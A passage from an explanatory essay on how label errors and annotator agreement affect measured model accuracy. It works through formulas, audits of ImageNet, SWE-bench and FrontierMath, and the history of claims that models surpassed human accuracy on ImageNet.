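In both of those experiments, the chance of a wrong label didn't depend on the particular image, but when people label images, it does. Cino and colleagues, for instance, found that the dermatologists they tested were right far less often on some photographs than on others. If the mistakes are related to something visible in the image, a model can learn to make them too.

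Suppose that 20% of the photographs show pale melanomas, which lack the usual dark pigment, and that every annotator labels these "nevus" (a harmless mole) and labels everything else correctly. The labels are 80% accurate, as in the earlier example, but a larger training set now just contains more pale melanomas with the same wrong label.

| | Random mistakes on 20% of items | Shared mistake on 20% of items |
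|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labels | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 68% | 100% |
| Model's oracle accuracy after ample training | about 100% | 80% |
| Model's measured accuracy on labels of the same kind | about 80% | 100% |

The annotators who agree perfectly produce the worse model, but it gets the better score. Goldberg was aware of this problem and quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that if judges share misconceptions, a formula that simulates them will also use the information badly.

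Most real mistakes fall between these two extremes. Guan and colleagues also studied photographs of the retina, which eye doctors grade on a five-point scale for damage from diabetes. Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time. A doctor who graded a photograph again later repeated the first grade 70.7% of the time. So much of the disagreement comes from individual doctors being inconsistent, which training can average out. Differences between doctors, such as one being stricter than another, can also partly cancel if the training data include grades from many doctors. Neither percentage measures how often all the doctors are wrong about the same photograph.

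Guan and colleagues trained a network to predict each doctor's grade separately and then weighted the predictions. Its error rate was 20.6%, compared with 23.8% for a network trained on the same doctors' average grade. The reference labels came from three retina specialists who discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus. If the network repeated a mistake that the specialists shared with the other doctors, its answer would still have counted as correct.

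Training a model on the majority vote of a large panel may add little accuracy beyond that of the vote. In the skin cancer study by Hekler and colleagues, a network trained on dermatologists' majority diagnoses was no more accurate than those diagnoses. Combining so many dermatologists' votes had probably already removed most of the random mistakes, as in Goldberg's pooled ratings. The network also had only a few hundred training images, so the result doesn't rule out that another model could have beaten the panel.

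### Is agreement between annotators a ceiling?

Another version of the objection concerns inter-annotator agreement, which researchers who collect labels usually report. Many have treated it as the highest score a model could reach, reasoning that if people agree on only 68% of the items, no program can be expected to do better.

A model that is more accurate than its annotators can agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two annotators are each 80% accurate on a two-class task and make independent errors. They agree on 68% of items, because both are right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). A perfect model agrees with each annotator whenever that annotator is right, which is 80% of the time. A model that is 90% accurate, with errors independent of theirs, agrees with each annotator on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of items. In this setting,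 a model's agreement with each annotator exceeds 68% when its accuracy exceeds 80%. Xu and colleagues develop this relation into a certificate.

In this example, the annotators' accuracy of 80% is a limit only on the measured score. A model that reaches this limit may have an oracle accuracy of 100%. If the annotators made all the same mistakes, they would agree on every item, and the perfect model would score below their agreement.

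Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the source of the belief that a system can't score higher than the agreement between its annotators. They found six papers on language processing that stated the belief explicitly, some by leading researchers, but none cited a source. A professional literature search service couldn't find one either. The service did find six papers describing 20 systems that had scored above the agreement between annotators, on tasks such as picking out medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in court testimony. The systems' median score was 0.836, and the median agreement was 0.75.

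The search was for counterexamples, so it can't show how common they are. The comparison is also a little unfair to the annotators. Most papers measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but measured the system with F1, which doesn't correct for chance. F1 combines the share of the system's positive answers that are right with the share of positive items it finds. The two measures match only when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when annotators mark phrases in a long text.

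Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) avoided this in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* by using the same measure for the model's agreement with the annotators and the annotators' agreement with each other. In their first simulation, each item is a number *x* drawn from a bell curve, and an annotator answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). An item with *x* = 1 gets a "yes" about 73% of the time. Two annotators each label half of 1,000 training items, and both label all 100 test items. A logistic regression model learns from the training labels and answers "yes" whenever it estimates that "yes" is more likely. Averaged over 100 runs, the model's F1 against the annotators was 0.67, and the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappa scores were 0.35 and 0.16.

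Annotators this erratic would worry most researchers, so the second set of simulations used more realistic ones. Richie and colleagues varied how consistent the annotators were, how much their thresholds for "yes" differed, and how much they relied on a second piece of information that the model didn't have. They also tried models that answered at random in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The model beat the agreement between annotators in 46 of the 54 combinations. One of the 46 was a case they consider realistic, with a kappa of 0.61, slightly different thresholds and a model that lacked some of the information.

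In all eight combinations where the annotators were more accurate than the model, the model lacked the second piece of information, and in seven of them its answers were also random. So the main condition for exceeding the supposed ceiling is that the model can use most of the information the annotators use. Goldberg's equation describes the same trade-off, except that the model there lacks non-linear skill rather than information. The proportion of 46 in 54 does not generalise, because Richie and colleagues chose the amounts of missing information so that both outcomes would occur.

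The model's lead grew when the two annotators' thresholds differed more. The model learned a threshold between theirs, which put it closer to each annotator than they were to each other. That makes the model more typical of the annotators, but it is more accurate only if the correct threshold also lies between theirs.

A weaker form of the belief still appears in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), which estimates an upper bound for models from how well a single person's answers match the pooled answers of everyone. The paper acknowledges that a model might exceed the bound, because the bound is only an estimate. But a model could exceed it even if the estimate were exact, because a model that always gave the pooled answer would match it perfectly, and a single person usually doesn't.

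### Models trained by weaker models

Recent work on this question mostly trains a strong AI model on a weaker model's labels, because researchers can then check both models against correct labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment by Burns and colleagues (2023), who trained a model at the level of GPT-4 on answers from one at the level of the much weaker GPT-2. The stronger model outperformed its supervisor, recovering a substantial part of the difference in capability between the two. The experiment was meant to stand in for people supervising models more capable than themselves, but a small model's mistakes may not resemble a person's.

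How much the student gains depends on which of the supervisor's mistakes it can learn. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for linear students that predict a number, with error measured as the squared distance from the correct value. In one example, the supervisors have an average error of 5, and the student's error is 3 when it can't represent most of their mistakes and 6 when it can. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that under favourable conditions the student's error shrinks as the square of the supervisor's, so a tenfold reduction in the supervisor's error brings a hundredfold reduction in the student's. Under other conditions, they find no improvement.

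Another approach is to remove bad labels before training the stronger model. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict from the weak model's internal activity whether each of its labels is right, and keeps only the labels predicted to be right. The student trained on these labels can then label data for an even stronger model.

A developer without correct labels can't easily tell which of these situations applies. Li and Cai construct two cases that have the same supervisor answers and the same student predictions, but the student's error is larger than its first supervisor's in one case and smaller in the other. Comparing the supervisors doesn't help, because an error they all share doesn't make them disagree. Some correct labels are necessary, although Li and Cai show that a small number can be enough.

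Testing the student on its supervisor's labels can be badly misleading. *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026) gives an example from a related task, predicting which point in a picture a person is looking at. One set of training labels repeated the position of a face. A student trained on those labels had an error of 0.174 when tested on labels of the same kind, which looked better than the 0.210 of a student trained and tested on human annotations.

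## What do wrong reference labels do to a score?

When a reference label is wrong, a model loses a mark for giving the right answer and gains one for making the same mistake. Whether label errors lower or raise the score therefore depends on how often the model makes the same mistakes as the annotators.

### When the mistakes are unrelated

Take a task with two classes, such as melanoma and nevus. Let *a* be the model's oracle accuracy and *e* the label error rate, the share of reference labels that are wrong. Suppose the model and the labels make independent errors, so a wrong label is equally likely whether or not the model gets the item right. The model then matches the reference label in two cases:

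- Both are right, which has probability *a*(1 − *e*).
- Both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)*e*. With only two classes, two wrong answers are always the same answer.

Adding the two gives

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*

If 6% of the labels are wrong, the scores come out as follows.

| Oracle accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 94.0% |
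| 99% | 93.1% |
| 96% | 90.5% |
| 80% | 76.4% |
| 50% | 50.0% |

If 6% of the reference labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model scores 94%. More generally, if a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong, and *e* is less than half, the highest expected score for a model whose errors are independent of the label errors is 1 − *e*. So if a model scores 97% on a large test set with 6% label errors, its errors can't be independent of the label errors.

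Label errors also shrink the gap between models by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, here 0.88, so models with oracle accuracies of 99% and 96% score 2.6 points apart instead of three. The errors also move scores away from 100%, where they vary least, so more items are needed to tell models apart. With correct labels, telling 99.0% from 99.5% took about 4,700 items per model. With 6% label errors, those models score 93.1% and 93.6%, and the same formula gives about 50,000 items per model if each model has its own test items. If both take the same test and err independently of each other, about 6,000 items are enough, because a wrong label on an item where they give the same answer affects both scores equally and cancels out.

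With many classes, a wrong prediction rarely matches a wrong label, so the second term nearly disappears and the score is about *a*(1 − *e*), which has the same ceiling of 1 − *e*.

Anyone who knows *e* can run the two-class formula backwards:

*a* = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

A score of 93.1% with 6% label errors implies an oracle accuracy of 99%. But this estimate is sensitive to the label error rate, *e*. If *e* is actually 5%, the same score implies an oracle accuracy of 97.9%, and at 7% it implies slightly more than 100%, which is impossible. Overestimating *e* by one point can therefore make a model that gets one item in a hundred wrong look flawless. The same problem arises when correcting for the error rates of an AI model that marks answers.

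### When the model repeats the mistakes

Independence is often a bad assumption, because a model trained on people's labels can learn the mistakes those people share. In the extreme case, a model repeats every wrong label and makes no other mistakes. Its oracle accuracy is 94%, but it scores 100%, six points higher than a perfect model.

To cover the cases in between, let *w* = 1 − *a* be the model's error rate and *c* the share of items on which the model and the label are both wrong. With two classes,

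measured accuracy = 1 − *w* − *e* + 2*c*

The formula starts from 100% and subtracts both kinds of error. This subtracts the shared mistakes twice, although they count as matches, so the last term adds them back twice. If the errors are independent, *c* = *we* and the result is the same as before. The largest possible *c* is the smaller of *w* and *e*, which gives these ranges when 6% of the labels are wrong:

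| Model's error rate | Score with no shared mistakes | Score with independent errors | Score with as many shared mistakes as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 76.4% | 86% |
| 6% | 88% | 88.7% | 100% |
| 4% | 90% | 90.5% | 98% |
| 1% | 93% | 93.1% | 95% |
| 0% | 94% | 94.0% | 94% |

In the last column, the score rises until the model is as accurate as its labels and then falls as the model gets better.

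The formula implies that a model outscores a perfect one whenever more than half of its mistakes are on mislabelled items. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a poor model with a 20% error rate can't do this, because its mistakes would have to coincide with label errors on more than 10% of items. A good model with a 4% error rate can do it easily, because its mistakes and the label errors only have to coincide on just over 2% of items.

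As a model improves, wrong labels also account for a larger share of its mismatches. If the model and the labels err independently, the label is wrong in about 20% of mismatches when the model's error rate is 20%, and in 86% when it is 1%. A developer who adjusts the model to remove mismatches will therefore mostly correct errors at first, but mostly introduce them once the model is more accurate than the labels.

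The skin cancer study by Hekler and colleagues showed such a reversal between two networks. Researchers in computational linguistics had described both effects earlier. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) cites Reidsma and Carletta's finding that random label errors often made a classifier's score too low. If an annotator overused one category, the score was often too high, because the classifier overused it too.

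Keeping only the items on which annotators agree is a common precaution, but it still leaves many unreliable labels. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman assume that annotators always agree on easy items and flip a coin on hard ones. If two annotators label 1,000 items and agree on 900, the 100 disagreements are all hard items, and the annotators should have agreed by chance on about as many others. With 95% confidence, up to 125 of the 900 agreed labels are coin flips. Two equally good programs could then differ by up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9 percentage points, through luck on those items. That figure comes from a very cautious bound, and the normal approximation, which they allow for large samples, gives about 16 answers.

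### How many labels are wrong?

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reported the first broad count of label errors, covering ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. In each dataset, a program flagged the items whose labels looked least plausible given a trained model's predicted probabilities. Five Mechanical Turk workers then checked each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was checked. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. The workers confirmed about half of the flags.

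| Dataset | Items | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 10,000 | 0.54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 2.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 50,000 | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 10,000 | 5.9% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 50 million | 10.1% (estimated) |

The label error rate averaged 3.3% across all ten test sets. Even a low rate matters when a model is accurate. The best CIFAR-10 model that Recht and colleagues tested differed from the labels on about 160 of 10,000 images, so the 54 known label errors could account for up to about a third of its apparent mistakes.

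These are minimum figures, because they leave out errors in the items that the program didn't flag. Northcutt and colleagues had experts review a random sample of unflagged ImageNet images, and they found fault with 16% of the labels. That would put the total near 20%. But in more than half of those cases the original label was acceptable and a second one also applied, as when a photograph shows two objects. The experts found a clearly better label for only 3.2% of the unflagged images. So ImageNet's label error rate could be anywhere from a few percent to 20%, depending on what counts as an error, and a perfect model's score would vary by nearly as much.

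Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models again after correcting the labels. The overall ranking hardly changed, but it changed drastically on the roughly 1,400 images that had a wrong label and a clear correction. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels of those images and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first.

Some of that reversal is automatic. A model that matches the wrong label can't match the corrected one, so a model that matches more of the original labels can match fewer of the corrected ones. The way the researchers found the errors probably also helped the ResNets. A ResNet-50 supplied the ImageNet predictions, and an image entered this group only if the workers preferred the label that ResNet-50 had suggested. ResNet-50 itself moved up to second place. The automatic part of the reversal doesn't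 explain why the larger and generally more accurate networks matched the wrong labels more often. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning systematic label errors, or that years of tuning against the same labels selected for networks that reproduce them.

They also estimated how common label errors would have to be for the overall ranking to change. They removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of mislabelled ones from 2.9%. At about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. This estimate is affected by the same bias in how they chose the images. It also assumes that the mislabelled images in a dataset with more label errors would resemble those in ImageNet.

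More recent work shows how hard it is to tell which label is wrong. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had 480 people relabel part of MNIST, about six per image. The new majority label differed from the original on about 3% of the images, twenty times the rate in the 2021 audit. The sample probably included many ambiguous digits, since the annotators were unanimous on only 60% of the images. On the other 40%, models scored about three points higher against the new labels than against the old ones.

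However, the original MNIST labels record the digit the writer meant to write. Suppose someone writes a 7 and six readers see a 1. The new label of 1 is an error if the oracle label is defined as what the writer meant, but a correction if it is defined as what most readers see. The three extra points show that the models classify digits more as readers do, which is an improvement only if the readers' majority defines the oracle label.

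Pavlovic and colleagues also relabelled a set of artificial digits whose labels came from a neural network. People's majority label differed from the network's on about 33% of the images. A small network trained on the machine-made labels matched them on 88% of the disputed test images, while one trained on people's majority labels matched them on 57%. Labels that people often reject can still follow a pattern that a model learns easily, and learning it raises the model's score on a test with the same kind of labels.

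### Audits in 2026

The most thorough recent audits cover coding and mathematics, where the answer is a program or a mathematical result rather than a class from a fixed list. Like classification tests, though, these tests score a model against an answer key that may be wrong.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model has to repair the code, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI had already screened the set by asking three software engineers to review each of 1,699 problems and keeping the ones without obvious faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected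 correct repairs. In one problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a working repair that uses another name fails.

The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems, but it comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. If nobody could solve those honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score was 80.9% and had risen only six points in six months.

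Some models passed faulty tests anyway, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, but the model's written reasoning named it and roughly which software version had introduced it. The model had apparently seen the project's public release notes in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Knowing the quirks of the tests can raise a model's score above what skill alone would achieve, just as repeating wrong labels can raise a classifier's score.

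OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken. Some tests rejected correct programs, and others accepted incomplete ones.

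The best models had meanwhile reached a pass rate of 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The score doesn't show whether it passed them because the tests were too lenient, because it guessed requirements that the instructions left out, or because it remembered the original code.

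FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, had an even larger share of errors. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem. From a second review of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about one problem in 20 needed correcting, which it compared to the error rate of ImageNet. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) shows that the corrected version, released in June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350. The first estimate was too low by a factor of about eight, even though it came from a random sample and qualified reviewers. The second reviewers apparently missed most of the errors that the first had missed.

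According to the news aggregator backlist (*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*), correcting the benchmark's errors raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. The many-class version of the formula predicts this rise, since a model that solves a problem correctly will seldom give the same wrong answer as the key.

Audits that start from a model's failures have a bias of their own. The flagging program in the 2021 study looked for labels that a model found implausible, and the SWE-bench Verified review covered only problems that o3 kept failing. If the model and the key share a mistake, neither method will notice. Suppose an audit corrects every wrong label that the model disagrees with and leaves the rest. The model then loses marks only for its unshared mistakes, so

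measured accuracy after the audit = 1 − (*w* − *c*) = *a* + *c*

Suppose a model has an oracle accuracy of 97% and all its mistakes match wrong reference labels. If 6% of the labels are wrong, the model scores 97%, which happens to be correct. A one-sided audit, which checks only the items where the model and the label disagree, raises the score to 100%. Such an audit can also replace a score that is too low with one that is too high. Finding the mistakes that the model and the labels share requires checking a random sample of the items on which they agree.

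### Do rankings survive anyway?

Many researchers accept noisy labels because they mainly want to know which model is better. Results with the corrected ImageNet labels support this practice, as do results on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images on which models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Each model's relative improvement over its predecessors was also similar on the two datasets, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

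*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) contains the proof behind the institute's advice to collect only one label per item. A researcher can pay for a fixed number of labels and wants to find the better of two classifiers on a two-class task. If the budget is large enough, labeling more items once each is more likely to identify the better classifier than labeling fewer items several times and taking the majority vote.

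With a fixed number of labels, it is better to compare two classifiers using one label per item than using a vote of three people on a third as many items. If each label is right with probability *q*, the expected gap between the classifiers' scores is the true gap times 2*q* − 1, or equivalently 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the label error rate. Voting raises this factor but leaves fewer items. Hoeffding's bound on the chance of picking the wrong classifier depends on the number of items times the square of the expected gap. If *q* is 80%, a vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, so the factor rises from 0.6 to 0.79 and the squared gap grows 1.74 times. For a vote of three, the squared gap never grows more than 2.25 times, which is too little to make up for having a third as many items.

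Suppose two classifiers are 85% and 80% accurate, labels are 80% accurate, errors are independent, and there is a total of 1,500 labels. The better classifier scores higher about 98% of the time with one label for each of 1,500 items, and about 95% of the time with three labels for each of 500 items. The full proof that one label per item is best goes beyond Hoeffding's bound but covers only large samples. For smaller samples, Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer, and a single label was consistently best.

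The result depends on assumptions that are reasonable for comparing ordinary models, including that a randomly drawn annotator is more likely to be right than wrong on every item. Dorner and Hardt can assume this because they define the correct label as the majority vote of the whole population of annotators, so their framework has no items that most people get wrong. Those are the items that matter when evaluating a model that detects cancers most doctors miss.

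They also assume that label errors don't favour the worse classifier. Only items on which the two classifiers differ affect the ranking. Let *B* be the share of items that only the better classifier gets right and *W* the share that only the worse one gets right. If the labels are right with probability *q*_b on the first group and *q*_w on the second, then

expected gap in scores = (2*q*_b − 1)*B* − (2*q*_w − 1)*W*

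If *q*_b is at least as high as *q*_w, the better classifier scores higher on average. This condition often holds, because items that a good classifier gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. It can fail if the worse classifier has learned the annotators' habits. Suppose the better classifier alone is right on 4% of items, the worse one alone is right on 2%, and the annotators are right on 60% of the first group but 95% of the second. The expected gap is 0.2 × 4 − 0.9 × 2 = −1, so the better classifier looks one point worse, and a larger test set makes this wrong result more certain.

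Collecting several labels per item can help here, as Dorner and Hardt acknowledge. With these numbers, the better classifier gets slightly ahead only once eleven people vote on each item. If the annotators were right only 40% of the time on the first group, voting would make the labels there worse, and the better classifier would stay behind however many people voted.

Wrong reference labels are likely to distort a comparison between a person and a model. The person tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators, as would a model trained to imitate them, and those mistakes count as correct. A model that is better than people will often be right where the labels are wrong and lose points for it, so the test can rank the person above the model.

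A correct ranking still doesn't show how accurate each classifier is. In the example with 1,500 labels, the classifiers that are right 85% and 80% of the time score about 71% and 68%. Recovering the 85% from the 71% requires knowing the label error rate, which can't be estimated from a test set with one label per item because such a set doesn't show how often annotators disagree. Dorner and Hardt make an exception to their advice when the exact accuracy matters more than the ranking. They also recommend collecting several labels for a small sample of items when designing a new test.

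## On what evidence were machines said to pass human accuracy?

Two of the best-documented claims that machines passed human accuracy concern ImageNet and the language benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE. In both cases, researchers published a human score, models overtook it on at least some tasks, and other researchers later examined how the score was obtained. On ImageNet they also relabelled the images, and the conclusion about whether models or people were more accurate changed more than once.

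### One person and 1,500 photographs

ImageNet's organisers ran a yearly contest that ranked programs by top-5 error, the share of images for which none of the five classes a program names matches the reference label. The 2014 winner, a neural network called GoogLeNet, had a top-5 error of 6.7%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) measured how well people do on the same task.

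The task is strange for a person, because nobody knows all 1,000 classes by heart, and more than 120 of them are breeds of dog. The researchers built a web page that showed an image next to the full list of classes, with 13 example pictures for each. Two annotators, A1 and A2, practised on it and then labelled images from the contest's test set.

| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
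| Test images labelled | 1,500 | 258 |
| Annotator's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |

Annotator A1 made significantly fewer mistakes than GoogLeNet, while annotator A2 made about twice as many as GoogLeNet. In nearly half of A2's mistakes, A2 had failed to spot the right class in the list. If A2 had been the only annotator, the 2013 winner, with an error of 11.7%, would already have counted as matching human accuracy. Other researchers adopted A1's error of 5.1% as the human figure.

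Even A1 could have done better with more practice. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute 18 of A1's roughly 76 mistakes to not knowing that a class existed, and note that the label is usually obvious once someone points it out. Without those 18 mistakes, A1's error would have been 3.9%.

A few months later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that six neural networks combined had a top-5 error of 4.94%. To their knowledge, this was the first published case of a program surpassing people on this task. They also warned that the result didn't make machine vision better than human vision in general, since their program still made mistakes on things that people find easy. For instance, it missed 38% of the images labelled "spotlight".

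The program led A1 by 0.16 percentage points. Its score came from 100,000 images, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.13 points either way. A1's score came from only 1,500 images, so its margin was about 1.1 points, and A1's long-run error could have been from 4.0% to 6.2%. If the program and A1 disagreed about as often as GoogLeNet and A1 had, an 80% chance of confirming a 0.16-point difference would require about 240,000 images, more than twice the size of the test set. At A1's average pace of about one image a minute, labeling them would take 4,000 hours.

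Those margins account for the choice of images but not the choice of person. The gap between A1 and A2 suggests that the choice of person mattered more.

The reference labels were another source of doubt. Russakovsky and colleagues found that 5 of the 1,500 images (0.3%) had wrong labels, which is already twice the program's lead. They found these by inspecting the mistakes of A1 and GoogLeNet, so they would have missed any wrong label that both matched.

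### Models that beat ImageNet's own labels

ImageNet's creators found images by searching the internet for each class and asking workers whether each result showed it. A worker who saw a picture of a school bus and the question "is this a passenger car?" might well say yes, without knowing that "school bus" was also a class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of the labels on new annotators, who selected some other class at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the images.

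*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) relabelled the 50,000 validation images, which researchers use as a public test set between contests. Six varied models proposed possible classes for each image. If all six agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. For each of the other 24,889 images, five workers saw up to eight candidate classes side by side and answered yes, no or maybe to each. An image could have several correct labels, and a model's top guess counted as correct if it matched any of them. The researchers dropped the 3,163 images left with no label.

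They then scored the original labels as though they were a contestant.

| | Accuracy on the new labels |
|---|---|
| Three best models combined | 91.2% |
| Noisy Student | 90.6% |
| BiT-L | 90.5% |
| Original ImageNet labels | 90.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.9% |

If the new labels are right, at least two models were more accurate than ImageNet's original labels by 2020. The lead is only half a point, but the method wasn't biased against the original labels. The original label was always among the candidates, and for animals the researchers counted it as a sixth vote because the workers often couldn't tell species apart.

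This claim compares the models with labels from a hurried labelling process, whereas the 2015 claim compared them with A1, who had practised and could see all the classes.

Beyer and colleagues also found that the best models had learned which labels that process tended to choose. More than three quarters of the images that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, but the original label names only one of these objects. A model that picked one of the correct classes at random would match the label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time. It had apparently learned from over a million training images which of several correct answers was likely to be the label, which A1 could hardly learn from 500. Having five guesses reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it. About 16% of A1's mistakes were on images with several objects,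 usually many more than five.

### Five trained people

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, gave people a much better chance. Three of the researchers first marked 182,597 predictions, made by 72 models on about 40,000 images, as right or wrong. They too allowed several correct labels per image, and a contestant had only one guess. Five of the researchers then trained for about two months, wrote a guide to telling similar classes apart, and labelled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set. The typical labeller spent 36 hours on this.

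| | ImageNet | Rebuilt test set | ImageNet, objects only | Rebuilt test set, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller E, best on ImageNet | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Average of the five | 95.2% | 94.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |

On the ImageNet images, the best model was slightly more accurate than the average labeller but significantly less accurate than the best labeller. On the rebuilt test set, it was less accurate than all five labellers, because the models' scores fell by 5 to 8 points while the labellers' scores hardly changed. The labellers made most of their mistakes on animals, especially dogs.

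Shankar and colleagues also compared their labellers with models from early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. All five labellers did better than the models, by 3 to 9 points. On this measure, the claims were premature by about five years. But the comparison used a different measure as well as different people, so it doesn't show that a better-trained A1 would have beaten the models under the 2015 rules, although the 18 avoidable mistakes suggest it.

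This study had a bias of its own, probably in favour of people. The labellers sat the test and also decided which answers were correct. They reviewed human and model answers mixed together, without seeing who had given them, but that can't help if all five misunderstood a class in the same way. Three had also seen the test images during the earlier review, though they waited six months before training. The two who hadn't, D and E, still scored higher than the best model, but D led by only two images in a thousand.

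### The models get a second hearing

Two years later, models were more accurate than people again. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a large model, made on the ImageNet images Shankar and colleagues had annotated. No earlier model had given some of these answers, so nobody had checked whether they were right. The title refers to a photograph of an unbaked bagel, which ViT-3B classified as a bagel but ImageNet labelled "dough".

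A panel of five reviewers discussed the difficult cases and searched the web for evidence. In one case they identified a yellow car as a taxi by working out the city from a bridge in the background. They struck out 298 of the 676 mistakes because the model's answer was acceptable, the case was unclear or the original label was wrong, which raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. The researchers reviewed the mistakes of a second model, Greedy Soups, in the same way and compared both models with labeller E on the 1,000 ImageNet images from the earlier study.

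| | All classes | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Labeller E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

The models' lead over E, the best of the five people, is small. On 1,000 images, E made about 26 mistakes and Greedy Soups about 14. If they never erred on the same image, McNemar's test gives a statistic of 3.0, below the 3.84 needed for significance. The lead would be significant only if they shared at least five mistakes. ViT-3B made about four fewer mistakes than E.

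The models also had an advantage in the review that may have affected how they ranked against E. The panel looked again at answers that a previous review or its own first round had rejected, and overturned about 30% of those rejections for ViT-3B. E's mistakes had been reviewed in 2020, but the 2022 panel rechecked only those on images that one of the models had also got wrong. If the same share of E's 26 mistakes had been overturned, E would have scored about 98.2%, between the two models. That estimate is probably too high, because E's mistakes were mostly on animals, whose labels tend to be less debatable than those for a cluttered desk.

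The panel judged about 40% of ViT-3B's remaining mistakes to be "major", meaning obviously wrong to anyone who understood the classes. In one of these, the model mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. A model can therefore be more accurate than a trained person overall and still fail on images that the person would find easy.

### ImageNet's labels in 2026

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators recheck the validation images and draw a box around each object. They concluded that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, that a third of the images show more than one class, and that 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. Earlier estimates of the share of wrong labels were 0.3% in 2014 and 5.8% in the 2021 audit. These studies used different definitions and partly different images, but the estimate has risen as people have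 checked more closely.

With the new labels, scores rise by up to 1.2 points for models trained in the usual way on ImageNet and by 5 to 6 points for general-purpose models that handle both text and images. A likely reason is that only the first group had learned the quirks of the old labels. A person taking the test hasn't learned them either, so comparisons that scored a single guess against the old labels may have underestimated human accuracy by a similar amount.

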